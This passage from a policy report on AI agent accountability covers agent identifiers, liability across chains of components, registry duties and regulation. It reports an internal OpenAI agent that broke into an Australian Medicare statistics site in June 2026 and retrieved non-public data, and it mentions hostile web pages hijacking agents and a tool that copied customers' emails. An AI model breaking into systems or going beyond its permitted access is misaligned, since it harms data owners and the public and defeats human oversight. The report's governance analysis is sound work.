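An agent identifier is a label by which others can recognise an agent. It can be linked to a person or company, which could help outsiders find someone accountable. In the 2025 index, ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed each web request so that websites could confirm its source. The signature identifies OpenAI's product but not the user who gave the task. A platform could give each user's agent a pseudonym and keep the user's identity private unless someone made a serious complaint. Victims would then have somewhere to complain, without every website learning who had visited it.

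Identifiers would work best for agents that run on a company's servers. Operators who run open-source software on their own machines can leave the identifier out, unless websites refuse agents without one. Websites would then have to distinguish agents from people, which is difficult. Crabby-rathbun had a GitHub account, which is a kind of identifier, but the account was not publicly linked to a person. Lotfi and colleagues note that agent identifiers and activity logs are neither standardised nor mandatory, and that they cost money and reduce privacy.

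### The breach of a Medicare portal

Even a large company with extensive records can fail to notice harm done by its agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent, not one contributed to an open platform, and it ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

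| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
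| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials had been told | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The longest delay was the 54 days before anyone at OpenAI documented the breach. The company had the records, but apparently nobody noticed the incident until staff found it in a retrospective review of billions of runs. A legal reporting deadline could have shortened the next 29 days, but it would have done little about the first 54 unless it also led the company to look sooner. In a chain of contributed agents, several publishers might each hold part of the evidence, and perhaps none of them would ever review it.

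OpenAI sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and did not help officials recognise a new kind of incident.

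### Who answers for harm

When a chain of contributed components causes harm, at least five parties may share responsibility. Each controls something the others don't and lacks information that another has.

| Party | What it controls | What it often doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| User | The task, the choice of components and their access | How remote components work |
| Publisher | A component's text, code and updates | Which other components it will work with |
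| Registry | Which components it lists and removes | What a component does after installation |
| Platform | Default permissions, stop controls and logs | Which risks a user's particular combination creates |
| Model maker | How the model responds to planted instructions | What the rest of the chain is doing |

One approach is to hold the user responsible for everything, which is simple and would give a victim such as Shambaugh one person to pursue. It also gives users a reason to limit what their agents can do. But the owner of a bicycle shop can't inspect the mail tool's server, and making the owner pay for a publisher's theft would not make the publisher more careful.

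Another approach is to ask who could most easily have prevented the particular failure. The publisher of postmark-mcp copied customers' emails on purpose, so he should answer for it. If a hostile web page hijacks an agent, the page's author is to blame, but the platform may have given the agent too much access by default and the model maker may have left a known weakness unfixed. This approach seems fairer, but it is slow and requires records that often don't exist. Staufer and colleagues describe the same difficulty with HubSpot's tool for building business agents, where neither HubSpot nor its customer can fully see or control the other's part.

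The two approaches can be combined. The user would answer to outsiders for what the chain does, and could then recover the cost from whichever publisher, platform or model maker had caused the harm. An outsider wouldn't need to understand the chain, and the other parties would still have a reason to be careful. But if the publisher responsible were anonymous or had no money, the user would bear the loss.

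### What current rules require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security duties for software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The law covers companies that charge for their software but exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a free skill on ClawHub would usually have no duties under it.

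The law sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines. The OpenClaw Foundation may fit this description. According to the law's preamble, hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market, so a registry that only hosts skills would probably not be subject to the main duties.

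The law is hard to apply to chains of skills. It defines software as computer code, and it is unclear whether that covers a skill written entirely in English, even though such a skill can do as much harm as a script. The law also requires manufacturers to take care when they build other people's components, including free ones, into a product. That helps customers who buy a finished agent, but the shop owner assembled the price report chain for the shop's own use, so no manufacturer is responsible for the chain as a whole.

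The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how organisations might identify agents, authorise them and link their actions to a person. The paper addresses a problem raised by the matplotlib case and by long chains of delegation, but it imposes no duties, and NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

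Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, divide responsibility clearly among the parties involved and require human approval at significant points. It also recommends checking whether that approval still works, which is useful given that 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on AI companies that don't quickly notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that took no reasonable steps to avoid harm their models caused.

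None of this was law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation on incident reports is only for officials to consider a reporting duty, with no start date. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that new laws could start in 2027. The plans are aimed mainly at companies that develop AI models, so they fit the Medicare case much better than a case involving a malicious skill. The Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication is more relevant to chained agents. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes it as a framework for managing risks when agents from different organisations interact, but it is guidance rather than regulation.

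### Duties for registries

The argument for putting duties on registries is that a single check can protect everyone who installs a component. A registry also has information that no single user has, including a publisher's other listings, earlier versions and complaints from other people. Removing a listing does not remove installed copies, so a duty to warn users could have helped people who had installed the Paperclip skills, if the registry kept a way to contact them.

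Volunteers object that they give their work away and can't take on the legal risks that a company can. Many would stop publishing if a bug in a free skill could cost them their savings, and large companies would then supply most of what remained. A registry run by a few volunteers could not review tens of thousands of skills. Because scanners raise many false alarms, a registry that feared liability might remove many harmless skills.

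This objection is strong against making hobbyists liable for honest mistakes or requiring any registry to guarantee that its skills are safe, but weaker against modest duties for the larger registries. Vercel is a company, and the foundation behind OpenClaw has full-time staff and corporate partners, so both could reasonably keep a fixed copy of each version, record a working contact for each publisher, answer reports within a set time and warn users about skills they have removed. Most of these tasks don't require anyone to judge in advance whether a skill is malicious. Small registries could have more time or fewer duties, much as European law places lighter duties on stewards than on manufacturers.

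A contact requirement would be a problem for some honest developers who have good reasons to remain anonymous. A registry could keep the contact details private and release them only under a court order. Determined criminals would still give false details, so the requirement would help more with careless publishers than with thieves.

The case for regulating registries rests on the malware campaigns. The three incidents are not evidence for these duties, because no malicious component from a registry is known to have caused any of them. Better checks on ClawHub would not have saved Yue's emails, identified the operator who embarrassed Shambaugh or kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare site.
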